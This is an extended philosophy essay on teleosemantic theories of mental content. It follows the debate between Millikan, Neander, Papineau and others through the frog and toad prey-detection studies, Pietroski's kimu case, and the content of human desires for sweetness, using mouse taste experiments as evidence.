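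Dretske and Millikan disagree most deeply about unreliable signs. Suppose again that nine out of ten honeybee dances have always led to withered flowers. No dance has ever guaranteed nectar, so on Dretske's definition no dance has ever indicated it, and it is hard to see how dances could have acquired the function of doing so. Dretske could add the condition that the flowers are fresh, but that would come close to assuming what the dance is supposed to indicate. Or he could say that a dance indicates a one-in-ten chance of nectar, but then a bee that finds withered flowers hasn't been misinformed, because there was such a chance. Millikan's theory avoids this problem because it doesn't require a guarantee.

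Many biological signals are more like these dances than like tree rings. An animal that bolts at every rustle may be wrong nearly every time and still do better than one that waits to be sure. *Indication and adaptation* (Godfrey-Smith 1992) concludes that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though in ways that point towards a better theory. One could loosen the definition of indication so that a sign only has to make something more likely. That would allow for the nervous animal, but a rustle makes many things more likely, including wind, mice and foxes. The looser definition would exclude none of these, so only the animal's history of selection or learning could determine which one is meant.

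## A frog catching flies: does selection settle one content?

Much of the debate over whether selection history can single out one content concerns a frog. The frog shoots out its tongue at flies, but also at lead pellets rolled past it. It seems natural to say that the frog has mistaken the pellet for a fly, but this is right only if the signal in the frog's brain is about flies. Philosophers who agree about how frogs evolved disagree about what the signal means.

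### What sets off a strike

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues studied what the fibres running from a frog's eye to its brain respond to. Earlier researchers had mostly tested these fibres with small spots of light. This team placed a leopard frog in front of a grey aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches (36 cm) across, and used a magnet on the outside to move objects around on the inside while an electrode recorded the activity of single fibres.

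Nearly all the fibres belonged to one of four types. Three types responded to sharp edges, moving edges and dimming light respectively. The fourth responded to small, dark objects with curved outlines. Each fibre of this type covered a patch of the visual field about 7 degrees wide and fired when a dark object up to 3 degrees wide (about two fingers at arm's length) moved into it. The fibre did not respond to the straight edge of a larger dark square, but it fired if the square came in corner first. Objects lighter than their background had almost no effect unless they cast a shadow.

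The team also waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye. The fibre didn't respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". They also noted that a frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move, and will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm if it moves like one.

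The German neurobiologist Jörg-Peter Ewert studied the same behaviour in the common toad, which turns towards prey before snapping at it. Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors*, describe tests on 20 toads. The researchers moved a black shape around each toad at a distance of 7 centimetres, against a white background. The shape began as a 2.5-millimetre square. They then made it two, four, eight and ten times as long, either along its direction of movement, like a crawling worm, or upright, across that direction. They counted how often per minute the toad turned towards it. Toads preferred the worm-like stripes, and they turned less often as the upright stripes got longer. So a toad might treat the same strip of card as prey or ignore it, depending on whether the strip moved lengthwise or sideways.

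The researchers then compared these results with the firing of nerve cells in paralysed toads shown similar stripes. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that the firing of a type of cell varied with stripe length exactly as the toads' turning did.

| Type of cell | Cells recorded | Correlation for worm-like stripes | Correlation for crosswise stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, R2 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
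| Retina, R3 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Retina, R4 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Thalamus and pretectum, TH3 | 21 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Optic tectum, T5(1) | 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Optic tectum, T5(2) | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Only the T5(2) cells matched the behaviour equally well for both kinds of stripe. They are in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain that receives signals from the eye, so the toad's brain seems to complete processing that begins in the eye. Even these cells didn't respond only to worm-like shapes.

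Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes later recordings from freely moving toads. When a stripe moved lengthwise, like a worm, a T5(2) cell fired faster and faster, and the toad turned just after the firing peaked. When the same stripe moved crosswise, the cell fired once or twice and the toad stayed still. After the researchers destroyed a neighbouring region that normally inhibits these cells, the cells and the toads responded to both movements in the same way. Young toads prefer the worm-like movement as soon as they change from tadpoles, before they have caught anything, which suggests that the preference comes from natural selection and not from learning.

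Ewert's name for the cells, "prey detectors", doesn't settle what their signals mean, because he defines prey by what toads try to catch. By that definition, a strip of card counts as prey if a toad turns towards it, whether or not the toad has made a mistake.

### Three contents and their errors

Philosophers usually simplify the biology and say that small, dark, moving things trigger the frog's signal. They then ask whether the signal means that there is a fly, some frog food, or just a small, dark, moving thing. The table shows which strikes would be mistakes under each of these contents. The last column concerns frogs with damage to the thalamus, which will snap at an experimenter's hand and even at their own legs.

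| If the signal means | Strike at a fly | Strike at an edible beetle | Strike at a pellet | Brain-damaged frog's strike at a hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fly" | correct | error | error | error |
| "frog food" | correct | correct | error | error |
| "small, dark, moving thing" | correct | correct | correct | error |

The need to explain misrepresentation doesn't settle whether the frog's signal means "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing", because all three allow for some errors. A teleosemanticist has to find some other reason for choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some early discussions assumed instead that the signal could be false only if it meant "fly" or "food".

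### Features that always occur together

Fodor thought that selection history gives us no reason to prefer one description of what the frog detects over another. He imagined a pond in which every fly is a small, dark, moving thing and every small, dark, moving thing is a fly. A frog that snaps at one also snaps at the other, and it eats equally well however we describe its target. So we could say that its detector's function is to detect flies, or to detect small, dark, moving things. If the content depends on which description we choose, teleosemantics hasn't shown that content is an objective part of nature.

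The same ambiguity can arise with real nerve cells. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) discusses cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. If carrying information were enough for representation, such a cell would plausibly represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, and a bit of texture all at once.

Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* offers an answer to Fodor's problem about the frog. Sober illustrated the distinction with a child's toy in which balls fall through several layers, each with smaller holes than the one above. The balls of each size have their own colour, and only the smallest, which are green, reach the bottom. There is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* being small, because a small ball gets through whatever its colour. This is so even though the green balls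 and the smallest balls in the toy are the same balls.

Two features can therefore always occur together even though only one of them makes a difference. In Fodor's pond, the frogs were fed by the nutrients in flies, not by the flies' dark colour or their membership of Diptera, the order of true flies. A beetle with the same nutrients would have been just as good. So selection seems to have favoured the frog's detector for finding food, which would solve Fodor's problem.

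### Links in one causal chain

But darkness did make a difference, even though it didn't feed the frogs. It helped set off the signal, and without the signal they would have caught nothing.

Neander showed how general this difficulty is with the example of antelopes in which selection favours a new form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. The new form takes up more oxygen, so the antelopes can live on higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. They are then better fed and more resistant to disease, escape predators and attract mates more easily, and leave more offspring. All of these effects help to explain why the haemoglobin spread. Selection favoured it *for* every one of them, so its function could be any link in the chain, or the whole chain.

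The frog's detector has a similar history. Its response to small, dark, moving things helped the frog catch them, and the nutrients they provided helped it survive and breed. Sober's distinction excludes features that played no part, such as the greenness of the balls or the thumping of the heart. But it excludes neither the look of the flies nor their food value, because both played a part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this problem would remain even in a pond full of pellets and pale, edible grubs, where dark moving things often weren't food and food often wasn't dark.

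A teleosemanticist who wants one content therefore needs a further principle to determine which link matters. Most proposals are based on either what made the frog's strikes useful or what triggered its signal.

### Frog food

Millikan treats the frog as she treats the honeybee. The tongue mechanism's function is to get food into the frog, and past strikes did this when there was food within range, so the signal means that there is frog food at that place and time. Darkness isn't part of the content, because once the tongue was on its way, the target's colour made no difference to whether the frog got fed.

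Basing a signal's content on what made the response useful can make that content too specific. Suppose that one fly in twenty carries a disease that kills frogs. Eating those flies never helped a frog to survive, and neither did eating a healthy fly within reach of a hungry crow. Neander objected in 1995 that, on Millikan's theory, the frog's signal must then mean something like "uninfected food, with no crow nearby". The spiders in the honeybee's flowers raise the same problem, but the frog example has attracted much more discussion.

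Millikan replied that the signal could have such an elaborate content only if the frog's visual system had the function of producing signals that matched it. That would require the system to be sensitive to something in the light reaching the eye that carried the information that the food was healthy and no crow was nearby, but nothing in the light carried that information.

Martínez has disputed this reply, and it does seem to rule out "food" as well as "healthy food", since the light reaching the frog's eye doesn't distinguish a fly from a well-made imitation either. Perhaps a small, dark, moving image carries information about food because most such things in the frog's surroundings are food. But if nineteen flies in twenty are healthy, the image carries information about *healthy* food nearly as well. Millikan could insist that "healthy" can enter the content only if the visual system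 can distinguish healthy food from infected food, but then "food" should enter only if the system can distinguish food from pellets. It is also unclear whether the reply fits her original theory, which seemed to let the consumer's needs decide the content.

Papineau also starts from what made the strikes useful, but he picks an earlier effect in the causal chain. The frog's prey-catching system is supposed to catch insects, so that the frog swallows them, so that nutrients enter its blood, so that it survives and breeds. Only the first of these effects is specific to that system, as pumping is to the heart. So the system's specific function is to catch flying insects, and the signal means that there is a flying insect in a certain direction.

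If frogs had desires, Papineau could use them to choose between "insect" and "food" as the content of the frog's state, but he thinks there is no good reason to believe they do. Separate channels of visual information guide a frog's strikes, its path around obstacles and its leaps away from looming threats, and brain damage can knock out one of these abilities and spare another. There doesn't seem to be any central place where a desire for food could combine with a belief about where food is.

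Papineau had earlier concluded that the signal's content was indeterminate. One could see the signal as part of a system for catching prey, a larger system for getting prey into the stomach, or a still larger one for digesting it, and each system has a different specific function. He changed his mind because we can explain how the larger systems work by treating the catching system as a single component, without mentioning signals. We need to mention the signal only when we explain how the catching system itself works.

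That explains why the signal belongs to the catching system, but not why the system's job is to catch insects in particular. When a frog catches a pellet, one could say the system did its job perfectly and the problem was the pellet. Its job would then be to catch small, dark, moving things, as Neander concluded in 1995. Papineau objects that she wrongly assumed a trait in a healthy animal can't fail merely because the environment is unhelpful. He seems right about this, since healthy sperm usually fail to fertilise an egg. But his objection shows only that catching a pellet *could* count as a failure of the system, and he still needs a reason to think it does.

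### A small, dark, moving thing

Neander later reached the same content with a different theory, which she called causal-informational. Its central idea is that sensory systems have functions to *respond* to things. A system responds to a thing if the thing causes it to do something. If the visual system has the function of producing a certain state, RED, in response to red things, then that function makes RED represent that something red is present.

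Small, dark, moving things caused the visual systems of ancestral frogs to produce the signal, and the frogs benefited because many of those things were food. But a fly's food value had no effect on the frog's eye, so an object with no food value that looked and moved the same way would have produced the same signal. Selection can favour only dispositions that some ancestors had, and no ancestral frog's visual system responded to nutrients. So selection can't have favoured frogs' visual systems for responding to nutrients, even though nutrients made it worthwhile to respond to small, dark, moving things.

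This reasoning would also apply to patterns of light, which do affect the eye. Neander therefore has to exclude them, and her full analysis has two clauses. In simplified form, a sensory representation R means that C is present, and not that some more proximal item P is present, if

1. selection favoured the sensory system for producing R in response to C, and
2. if selection also favoured the system for producing R in response to P, it did so because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

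A small, dark, moving thing reflects a pattern of light into the frog's eye. Selection favoured frogs that responded to both the thing and the light, but they responded to the light as a means of responding to the thing, not the reverse. So the signal is about the thing. We can't go further and say that it is about food, even though responding to dark things was a means of getting food, because the signal can only be about something the frog's visual system responded to, and that system never responded to food value.

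On this view, a toad's signal would have a more complicated content. Ewert's experiments show that toads respond to an object's shape in relation to its movement, so the signal would mean roughly that something longer than it is tall is moving lengthwise. Toads with damage to the region that inhibits their T5(2) cells would then be mistaken when they turned towards a crosswise stripe. Healthy toads can make mistakes too. Ewert reports that they snap at the front end of a black stripe moving like a worm on a white background. When the stripe is white and the background black, they snap at the back end and usually miss. The signal then apparently misrepresents the target's location, whatever it represents about the target's nature.

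Neander's theory easily avoids the problem of the infected flies. No frog's eye has ever responded to the absence of disease or of crows, so neither absence is part of the content. She also argued that her theory fits the science of vision better than Millikan's does. On mainstream theories, a visual system has to represent an object's surface features before it can represent deeper ones, such as whether the object is good to eat. But Millikan's theory implies that the frog's visual signal represents food without representing how the food looks.

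This argument seems strong as an explanation of how a frog's brain processes an image, but weaker as an explanation of why frogs shoot out their tongues at all, because the sight of a small, dark thing is no reason to eat it. Withrington (2024), in *Frogs recognize prey*, tries to include both causes and behaviour in a single theory, and favours prey as the content.

Toads may also be more sensitive to food value than the argument assumes. In *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, Wang and Ewert describe tests with eight worm-like dummies. Researchers showed a toad one dummy until it stopped turning towards it, then showed it another. Some dummies revived the response and others didn't, so toads can tell apart patterns that all look worm-like. Wang and Ewert suggest that this habituation may keep a toad from repeatedly approaching the same wind-blown leaf. A toad's *behaviour*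 may therefore come to depend, indirectly, on whether something is food, since a leaf can keep reappearing but an eaten worm can't. Neander could answer that the leaf still sets off the signal and the toad has merely stopped acting on it. Whether that is true would depend on where in the brain the change takes place.

Other critics question the requirement that a representation's content must be able to cause it. Millikan pointed out that tomorrow has never caused a thought about tomorrow. Neander offered her theory only for sensory representations, so this isn't a counterexample, but the theory would need a supplement to cover human thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an objection by Todd Ganson that applies even to perception. Some of the cues that the visual system uses to judge distance tend to go with a certain distance although the distance doesn't cause them.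 If so, the requirement seems to rule out content that we would normally expect such perceptions to have.

### A kind of thing, or no single answer

Some philosophers have tried to avoid choosing between food and appearance. Nicholas Agar proposed in 1993 that the signal means "small, dark, moving frog food", which includes every property that helped bring about the selection. But this makes the content a list of properties, so the frog would be wrong about a pale fly as well as a dark pellet.

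Martínez asks instead why small, dark, moving things in the frog's surroundings were so often nutritious. They were mostly animals of a certain kind, and the nature of that kind explains both why its members look and move as they do and why they are nutritious. Philosophers call such a kind a homeostatic property cluster, a group of features that regularly occur together because of some underlying mechanism. Martínez concludes that the signal represents the kind, so it means something like "fly". In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga combines this idea with Millikan's theory and extends it to representations that aren't about natural kinds. He calls his version "explanation-based teleosemantics".

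This answer helpfully explains why the links in the chain went together, and it would work well for a frog that ate only flies. But Lettvin and colleagues describe a frog that leaps at anything resembling an insect or a worm, and its ancestors presumably benefited from eating many unrelated species. The members of a kind broad enough to include all these species might share little beyond being small, mobile and edible, in which case "fly" would just be a convenient label for frog food.

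One could also accept that nothing settles the matter. Dennett thinks this is harmless, in line with his view of the two-bitser. Bergman (2021) distinguishes the complaint that a theory gives a representation an implausible content from the complaint that it fails to give it a unique one, and he argues that in the frog's case the lack of a unique content is tolerable. The uncertainty is more like vagueness than like Quine and Davidson's radical indeterminacy. It leaves open several closely related contents but excludes unrelated ones, such as water lilies. Bergman thinks this view also explains why philosophers have argued about the frog for so long without agreeing.

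He also holds that there are good reasons to think the indeterminacy doesn't spread to human beliefs and desires. This matters because many more people would be troubled to learn that nobody ever has a definite belief than that frogs have slightly vague signals. There is some support for his view, because Joan can believe that something is small, dark and moving while doubting that it is food, and she can look for food that is large and still. Her thoughts about food and her thoughts about appearances lead to different actions, whereas the frog has one signal that leads to one kind of strike.

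### Creatures that climb towards red

In 1992 the philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a case in which appearance and benefit differ greatly. The kimu are colour-blind animals. A mutation gives one of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. The animal enjoys being in this state, so every morning it climbs the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the hill-climber escapes them.

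On Neander's theory, B means that there is something red. On Millikan's, it means that there are no snorf, or fewer of them, in that direction, because seeing red things helped kimu only by leading them away from snorf. Pietroski finds this incredible, because present-day kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one standing in front of them. If someone planted a red flag in the middle of a pack of snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk over to it.

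Both theories predict that the kimu will walk towards the flag, so the flag alone doesn't decide between them. They differ over whether the kimu has made a mistake. On Millikan's theory, it has wrongly represented the place as safe, while on Neander's it has correctly represented something red and the danger it faces is bad luck. The same question arises about Dretske's bacterium, which dies after following a bar magnet.

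Millikan accepts the consequence that Pietroski finds incredible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that the properties that cause a representation needn't be the ones it represents. A tortoise can't see that a plant is nutritious, but she thinks it can represent that there is food in a certain direction. This is persuasive for the tortoise, which regularly eats what it finds, but less so for the kimu, which benefit from avoiding snorf without knowing it and otherwise do nothing with snorf or safety.

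Carolyn Price defended Millikan by arguing that ascribing content should make sense of behaviour, and that wanting to avoid snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see red. But people climb hills to see sunrises, which is reasonable even when there is no predator to avoid. Price's argument also relies on an idea she takes from Davidson and Dennett, that we ascribe beliefs and desires to show that an animal's behaviour is rational. This is a little surprising in a defence of a theory that was supposed to make content independent of how well an interpretation works.

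Papineau seems to have the best reply. He thinks Pietroski's story leads us to imagine more than it describes. We picture the kimu with a general visual system, whose states could help them find apples or avoid blood as well as enjoy the sunrise. In such an animal, all these activities would succeed because red is present, so a theory based on success would also say that B means red. But if B only makes the kimu walk in a direction that used to be safe, it is less strange to say that B represents safety.

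This reply makes the content of B depend on how the rest of the animal uses it. Two kimu could have the same cells, with the same response to red, and the cells could mean different things because one animal had uses for red that the other lacked. Neander would say that B means red in both. A biologist could tell the two kinds of kimu apart, but could not use the same methods to find out whether Papineau or Neander was right about them.

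### Which part of the history matters

Millikan and Neander can agree on everything that happened to the frog's ancestors and still disagree about what its signal represents. Both can accept that small, dark, moving things set off the signal, that enough of those things were food, and that frogs which caught them left more offspring. Neander's point about sensitivity concerns what selection could have favoured, but it doesn't contradict Millikan's account of that history. Millikan claims that selection favoured snapping because snapping brought in food, and Neander agrees. Millikan doesn't claim that selection favoured eyes that detect nutrients.

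The dispute is therefore about which part of the history fixes content. Neander chooses what the signal-producing mechanism was selected to respond to, Millikan chooses what had to be true for the response to be beneficial, and Papineau chooses the most immediate success specific to the system. Further facts about the past could change the content each theory assigns, but we can't use them to choose between the theories.

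The theorists mostly argue for their choices by pointing to what each content would explain. "Small, dark, moving thing" helps to explain how a frog's brain sorts images, and "frog food" helps to explain why sorting them that way kept frogs alive. If the right content depended on which of these someone wanted to explain, the theory would rely on interpretation, which it was designed to avoid. Interpretation would have only a modest role, since history alone would still determine the possible contents. A teleosemanticist could avoid even this by saying that the signal has both contents, each fixed by a different part of the same past. A frog that swallowed a pellet would then have correctly represented it as a small, dark, moving thing but incorrectly represented it as food.

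## A taste for sugar: what human desires are for

Joan wants something sweet, so she eats some chocolate. It tastes sweet, and its sugar enters her blood and gives her energy. Among her ancestors, people who ate sweet things when they could find them were often better fed and left more descendants. So one could say that Joan wants the taste, or the sugar, or even to survive and reproduce.

Kingsbury, in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, uses sugarless candy to separate the taste from the sugar. Sweet things contained sugar in the environment where human appetites evolved, but now they may not. Kingsbury has no doubt that sugarless candy satisfies a desire for something sweet. If it provides no energy, the fault lies with the environment, not the desire. The candy resembles the pellet that a frog snaps at, except that Joan may know from the label that it has no sugar, in which case she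 makes no mistake.

The table shows which events would give Joan what she wants under each candidate content.

| If Joan wants | Sugarless candy | Sugar through a stomach tube | Chocolate, but she never has children |
|---|---|---|---|
| a sweet taste | yes | no | yes |
| sugar, for energy | no | yes | yes |
| to reproduce | no | no | no |

Most people would choose the first row. A teleosemanticist has to show that Joan's history also supports that choice, which is harder because more than one kind of history has shaped what she does.

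### Several histories in one person

Millikan thinks a person's purposes come from many kinds of selection. The University of New England's summary of one of her lectures, *Philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan speaks on 'The Tangle of Biological Purposes'* (2009), mentions about half a dozen levels, from genes to public languages, which sometimes cooperate and sometimes conflict.

Several of these could affect Joan at an office party. Natural selection favoured a liking for sweet things because it got her ancestors to eat sugar. Learning may have given her habits other functions. Millikan (2021), in *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, imagines that you smile whenever she blinks, and that your smiles make her blink more. Her blinking then has the function of making you smile, even if she never thinks of this, consciously or unconsciously. Similarly, if Joan keeps visiting the sweet jar at reception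 because the receptionist chats to her, the function of her visits is to get company. The birthday cake belongs to a custom, and Millikan holds that the purpose of a custom is whatever makes people go on copying it. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, a set of course notes, points out that the people who copy a custom needn't know its purpose. Joan has also promised her dentist that she will give up sugar. If she takes a slice of cake, she acts in line with her inherited liking and the custom but against her plan.

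On Millikan's view, the plan is not Joan's only real purpose. Trakakis explains why in *Varieties of Meaning*, a review of Millikan's 2004 book of that name. Someone may consciously intend not to blink while their reflex for keeping things out of the eye makes them blink. Millikan thinks the intention and the reflex have equally real purposes because both originate in some form of selection, though most people would say the reflex has a purpose only metaphorically. She thinks a person's purposes consist of the purposes of their parts and the ways those parts are designed to work together.

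These purposes can be on an equal footing without Joan *wanting* them all. Millikan herself distinguishes purposes that an animal merely has from those it pursues by making and using inner representations. The blink reflex, for example, can keep sand out of an eye without anything in the animal representing sand. Similarly, providing energy can be a function of Joan's liking for sweet things even if none of her desires is about energy.

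*Purposes, Parts, and Persons (2020)* argues that Millikan ties intentions too closely to biological purposes. The paper accepts that both intentions and the neural mechanisms behind them plausibly have functions, but denies that intentions are purposeful *only* because of those functions. It relies on biologists' distinction between proximate explanations, which concern how something works now, and ultimate explanations, which concern why it evolved. Joan's intention to open the drawer would be purposeful in the proximate sense and her neurons in the ultimate sense, so the intention's purpose wouldn't reduce to the neurons' purpose. The distinction is useful, but Millikan could accept that the intention explains Joan's movements now and still ask what makes it an intention to open the drawer, which is the question her appeal to history was supposed to answer.

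Contraception makes the difference between functions and wants clearer. In *Against Nature*, Pinker asks why people work so hard to avoid having children if natural selection favours genes for being fruitful. Selection favoured sexual desire largely because it led to children. But Papineau lists sex itself, alongside water and social esteem, among the results that human motivations have the specific job of producing. On that view, a couple using contraception can fully satisfy their sexual desire, just as Joan can satisfy her desire for something sweet with sugarless candy.

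Their intention to avoid pregnancy is different, because it aims to prevent the result that natural selection depends on. Even so, they need not have conflicting desires. If neither of them wants a child, what they want conflicts only with an effect that helped their ancestors' desires to spread. If one of them also longs for a baby, their desires conflict too, and the couple can weigh one against the other. Millikan (2021), in *On the Rumored Takeover by the Genes and the Memes*, discusses the worry that explanations in terms of genes and copied customs will replace those in terms of beliefs and intentions. An evolutionary explanation of sexual desire couldn't easily do that here, since it doesn't tell us why this couple is using contraception.

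### Mice that cannot taste sweetness

Sweetness and calories usually come together, so researchers who want to know which one an animal works for have to separate them. One way is to use mice without a working copy of *Trpm5*, a gene that taste cells need to signal sweetness.

The review *Dietary sugars* describes studies in which such mice were given sucrose, or table sugar. In the best-known study, from 2008, de Araujo and colleagues found that the mice came to prefer sucrose solutions because of their calories alone. Drinking sucrose also released dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, in the mice's ventral striatum. Sweet tastes release dopamine there too, so taste and calories seem to reach the same reward system by different routes.

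*Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* reports a later experiment on how the calories have this effect. The researchers suspected that certain neurons in the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control appetite, were responsible. On alternating days, they gave sweet-blind mice sucrose on one side and sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories, on the other. They then measured how strongly each mouse favoured the sucrose side. Two control groups favoured it 70% and 79% of the time. Mice in which the researchers had destroyed the suspected neurons favoured it 50% of the time, which is no preference. One of the two reported p-values was 0.099, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages.

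These results suggest that the mice wanted sugar or energy rather than taste. But the mice without the neurons had also swallowed real sugar, and they no longer learned from its calories. A mouse therefore seems to be rewarded by a brain signal that normally accompanies nutrients, and one could insist that the mouse wants the signal. "Energy" may also be too broad a description of what the mice want. According to *Dietary sugars*, sweet-blind mice given a choice of two bottles for 24 hours learned to prefer glucose but not fructose, although the two sugars contain about the same number of calories.

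Taste matters as well. *Ablation of TRPM5 in Mice Results in Reduced Body Weight Gain* compared ordinary female mice with mice that lacked the TRPM5 gene. When given high-fat food and a chocolate ball, both groups ate similar amounts of the high-fat food. But the ordinary mice ate 9 kilocalories of chocolate a day, while the others ate 3. Adding the chocolate raised the ordinary mice's total intake from 16 to 18 kilocalories, while the others stayed at 13. The ordinary mice apparently ate the extra chocolate for its taste rather than because they needed the energy. But the gene also affects bitter and savoury tastes, so the groups may have differed in more than their response to sweetness.

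If an animal wants whatever reinforces its behaviour, as Dretske held, then mice want both sweetness and glucose. But something can reinforce a desire without being what the desire is about. In the sucralose experiment, the mice learned to favour one side, so perhaps the nutrients led them to want the drink on the left without anything in their brains representing energy. None of the experiments supports the view that the desire is for reproduction, since the mice learned their preferences within their own lifetimes, whether or not they ever had offspring.

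The same may be true of people. If Joan's body responds to nutrients as a mouse's does, she might come to prefer real chocolate to the sugarless kind for reasons that have nothing to do with its taste. She would probably still say that she just likes it better.

### Papineau's theory: desires first

Papineau's theory of human thought explains desires first, then uses them to explain beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a desire's content is the effect that led some past selection process to favour that desire or, more precisely, the ability to form desires of that type. The effect is something that helped our ancestors if the process was natural selection, or something that rewarded the person herself if it was learning. A belief's content is the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires it combines with.

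Suppose Joan's desire has the function of getting something sweet into her mouth. Together with one of her beliefs, it leads her to open the top drawer. This will satisfy the desire if there is something sweet inside, so her belief is that there is something sweet in the top drawer. The belief has this content whatever caused it. If Joan finished the chocolate yesterday and has forgotten, her belief has the same content but is false.

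Suppose a colleague hears her rummaging in the empty drawer and offers her a toffee. Her desire is satisfied, but her belief is still false. Papineau discusses a similar case, in which a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and happens to find a pool on the way. The monkey gets the water its thirst is for, but its belief hasn't served its function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to the presence of water in the stream.

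Nobody acts on just one belief, though. Joan also believes that the drawer is unlocked. Together, her two beliefs lead to success if the drawer is unlocked and contains something sweet, but we can't tell from this which belief has which content. Papineau solves this by comparing different sets of beliefs. When Joan wants her keys, her belief about the lock combines with a belief that her keys are in the drawer. These two lead to success if the drawer is unlocked and contains her keys. Both sets include the same belief and both require an unlocked drawer, so the content of the shared belief must be that the drawer is unlocked.

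The word "guarantees" causes more trouble. Kingsbury points out that someone tied to a railway track in front of a train may have every relevant true belief and still not survive. Success also depends on things like gravity and oxygen, and Joan may have no beliefs about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the account needs some further change but that it is unclear what. Millikan avoids the problem because her Normal conditions explain past successes without guaranteeing new ones.

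Another objection is that some beliefs may be useful because they are false. Most people seem to have an inflated view of their social standing, and Papineau supposes, for the sake of argument, that selection favoured this because it made people more enterprising. The belief that one is popular would then perform a function when one isn't. Papineau replies that such a belief has two functions, as large earlobes might help with both hearing and cooling, and that only the function of guiding action towards what the person wants determines the belief's content. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100 still needs to be popular to get the money.

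### How far along the chain does a desire reach?

This theory can give Joan's belief a definite content only if her desire has one too. But as with the frog, selection favoured a whole chain of effects, from eating something sweet to absorbing sugar, having more energy and having children. As with the desire for water, Papineau takes the desire's content to be its *specific* function, the most immediate effect it is supposed to have. Joan's desire fulfils this function once she eats the chocolate, even if her gut can't absorb the sugar or she never has children.

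Schulte questioned in 2019 whether this fully removes the indeterminacy. One difficulty is that the desire also has effects *before* the chocolate reaches Joan's mouth, such as making her hand move. If the specific function is simply the nearest effect, she seems to want to move her hand. Papineau could answer that the desire has no fixed connection with any movement. Combined with other beliefs, it would make her go to a shop or phone a friend, and the common result of all these actions is that she eats something sweet. This seems right, but in each case the desire also makes some plans more attractive to her than others. That effect is even more immediate, and it isn't obvious why it doesn't count.

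Kingsbury argues that sweetness may not belong to the chain, because sugar, not its taste, fed our ancestors. The taste would then be a side effect of eating sugar, and the desire's function would be to get sugar. Sugarless candy would leave the desire unsatisfied, which seems wrong.

Kingsbury's solution relies on Millikan's notion of a consumer. The consumers of Joan's desire are the mechanisms that use it as a representation to draw inferences and cause actions. Her digestive system benefits when she eats sugar, but it doesn't use the desire in this way. When the consumers work as they should, they combine the desire with beliefs about which things are sweet and where to find them, and those beliefs lead her to the drawer. So the desire is for something sweet. Fodor suspected that this kind of answer depends on having "sneaked a look" at what the person wants before deciding what the desire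 is for. Kingsbury replies that we may have to look at the content to *find out* what the function is, but that history makes it the function whether or not anyone looks.

That reply is fair, but it would be harder for Papineau to use, because the solution needs beliefs that are already about sweetness, and on his theory beliefs get their contents from the desires they help to satisfy. He could say instead that sweetness was part of the chain, because tasting something sweet presumably encouraged our ancestors to keep eating it and look for more, and so helped them to get sugar. He could also appeal to learning. If sweet tastes rewarded Joan as a child, then learning favoured her desire partly for producing such tastes, whatever natural selection favoured. But the mouse experiments suggest that nutrients reward animals too, so learning might give her desire two functions. History would then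 leave it slightly indeterminate whether she wants a sweet taste or a sweet food that nourishes her.

### Desires that no one has had before

No genes have spread because they made people want a new phone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man who wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. Nobody has had this desire before, so it can't get a function from what earlier desires of the same type did. If a desire needed such a history to have content, his would have no content.

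Millikan's notion of a derived function is meant for cases like this. An octopus can change its skin pattern to match its surroundings. Selection favoured the mechanisms that do this because they hid earlier octopuses, so camouflage is their *direct* proper function. The patterns they produce have camouflage as a *derived* proper function. A pattern that appears on one patch of gravel also has the more specific function of hiding the octopus there, even if no octopus has shown that pattern before. A badly formed pattern still has its function, as does the diseased heart that Millikan describes.

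On this account, selection favoured the mechanisms that form our desires because those desires led our ancestors to bring about what they wanted. A new desire produced by these mechanisms has the derived function of bringing about its own fulfilment. But this doesn't explain why a particular brain state counts as a desire to bury a phone rather than a desire to sell it.

Here, Millikan and Papineau rely on the fact that thoughts have parts. Papineau's example is "old tables make good toothpicks", which he doubts anyone had thought before he wrote it. We understand it because the concepts of tables and toothpicks already have contents, and we know what combining them in this way does. Similarly, the man with the phone may already have wanted to bury a dead hamster and believed that his phone was broken. These earlier thoughts would help give his concepts of burying and phones their contents,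 and his new desire combines those concepts. Kingsbury makes the same point in terms of Millikan's mapping rules. The rule that pairs desires with states of affairs covers desires that nobody has had, just as the rule for honeybee dances covers angles at which no bee has danced.

This also helps with some desires that can't bring about their own fulfilment. Joan may want it to stop raining. Her desire has never stopped any rain, but her concept of rain has been useful in other thoughts, such as those that lead her to take an umbrella. Desires to change the past are a harder case, because no such desire has ever succeeded. Still, beliefs about the past are useful. If Joan knows that it rained heavily last night, she can avoid the path that floods. She also has desires to change things within her control, such as her dentist appointment. She could combine her concepts of the past and of change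 to wish that she had never sent a certain email.

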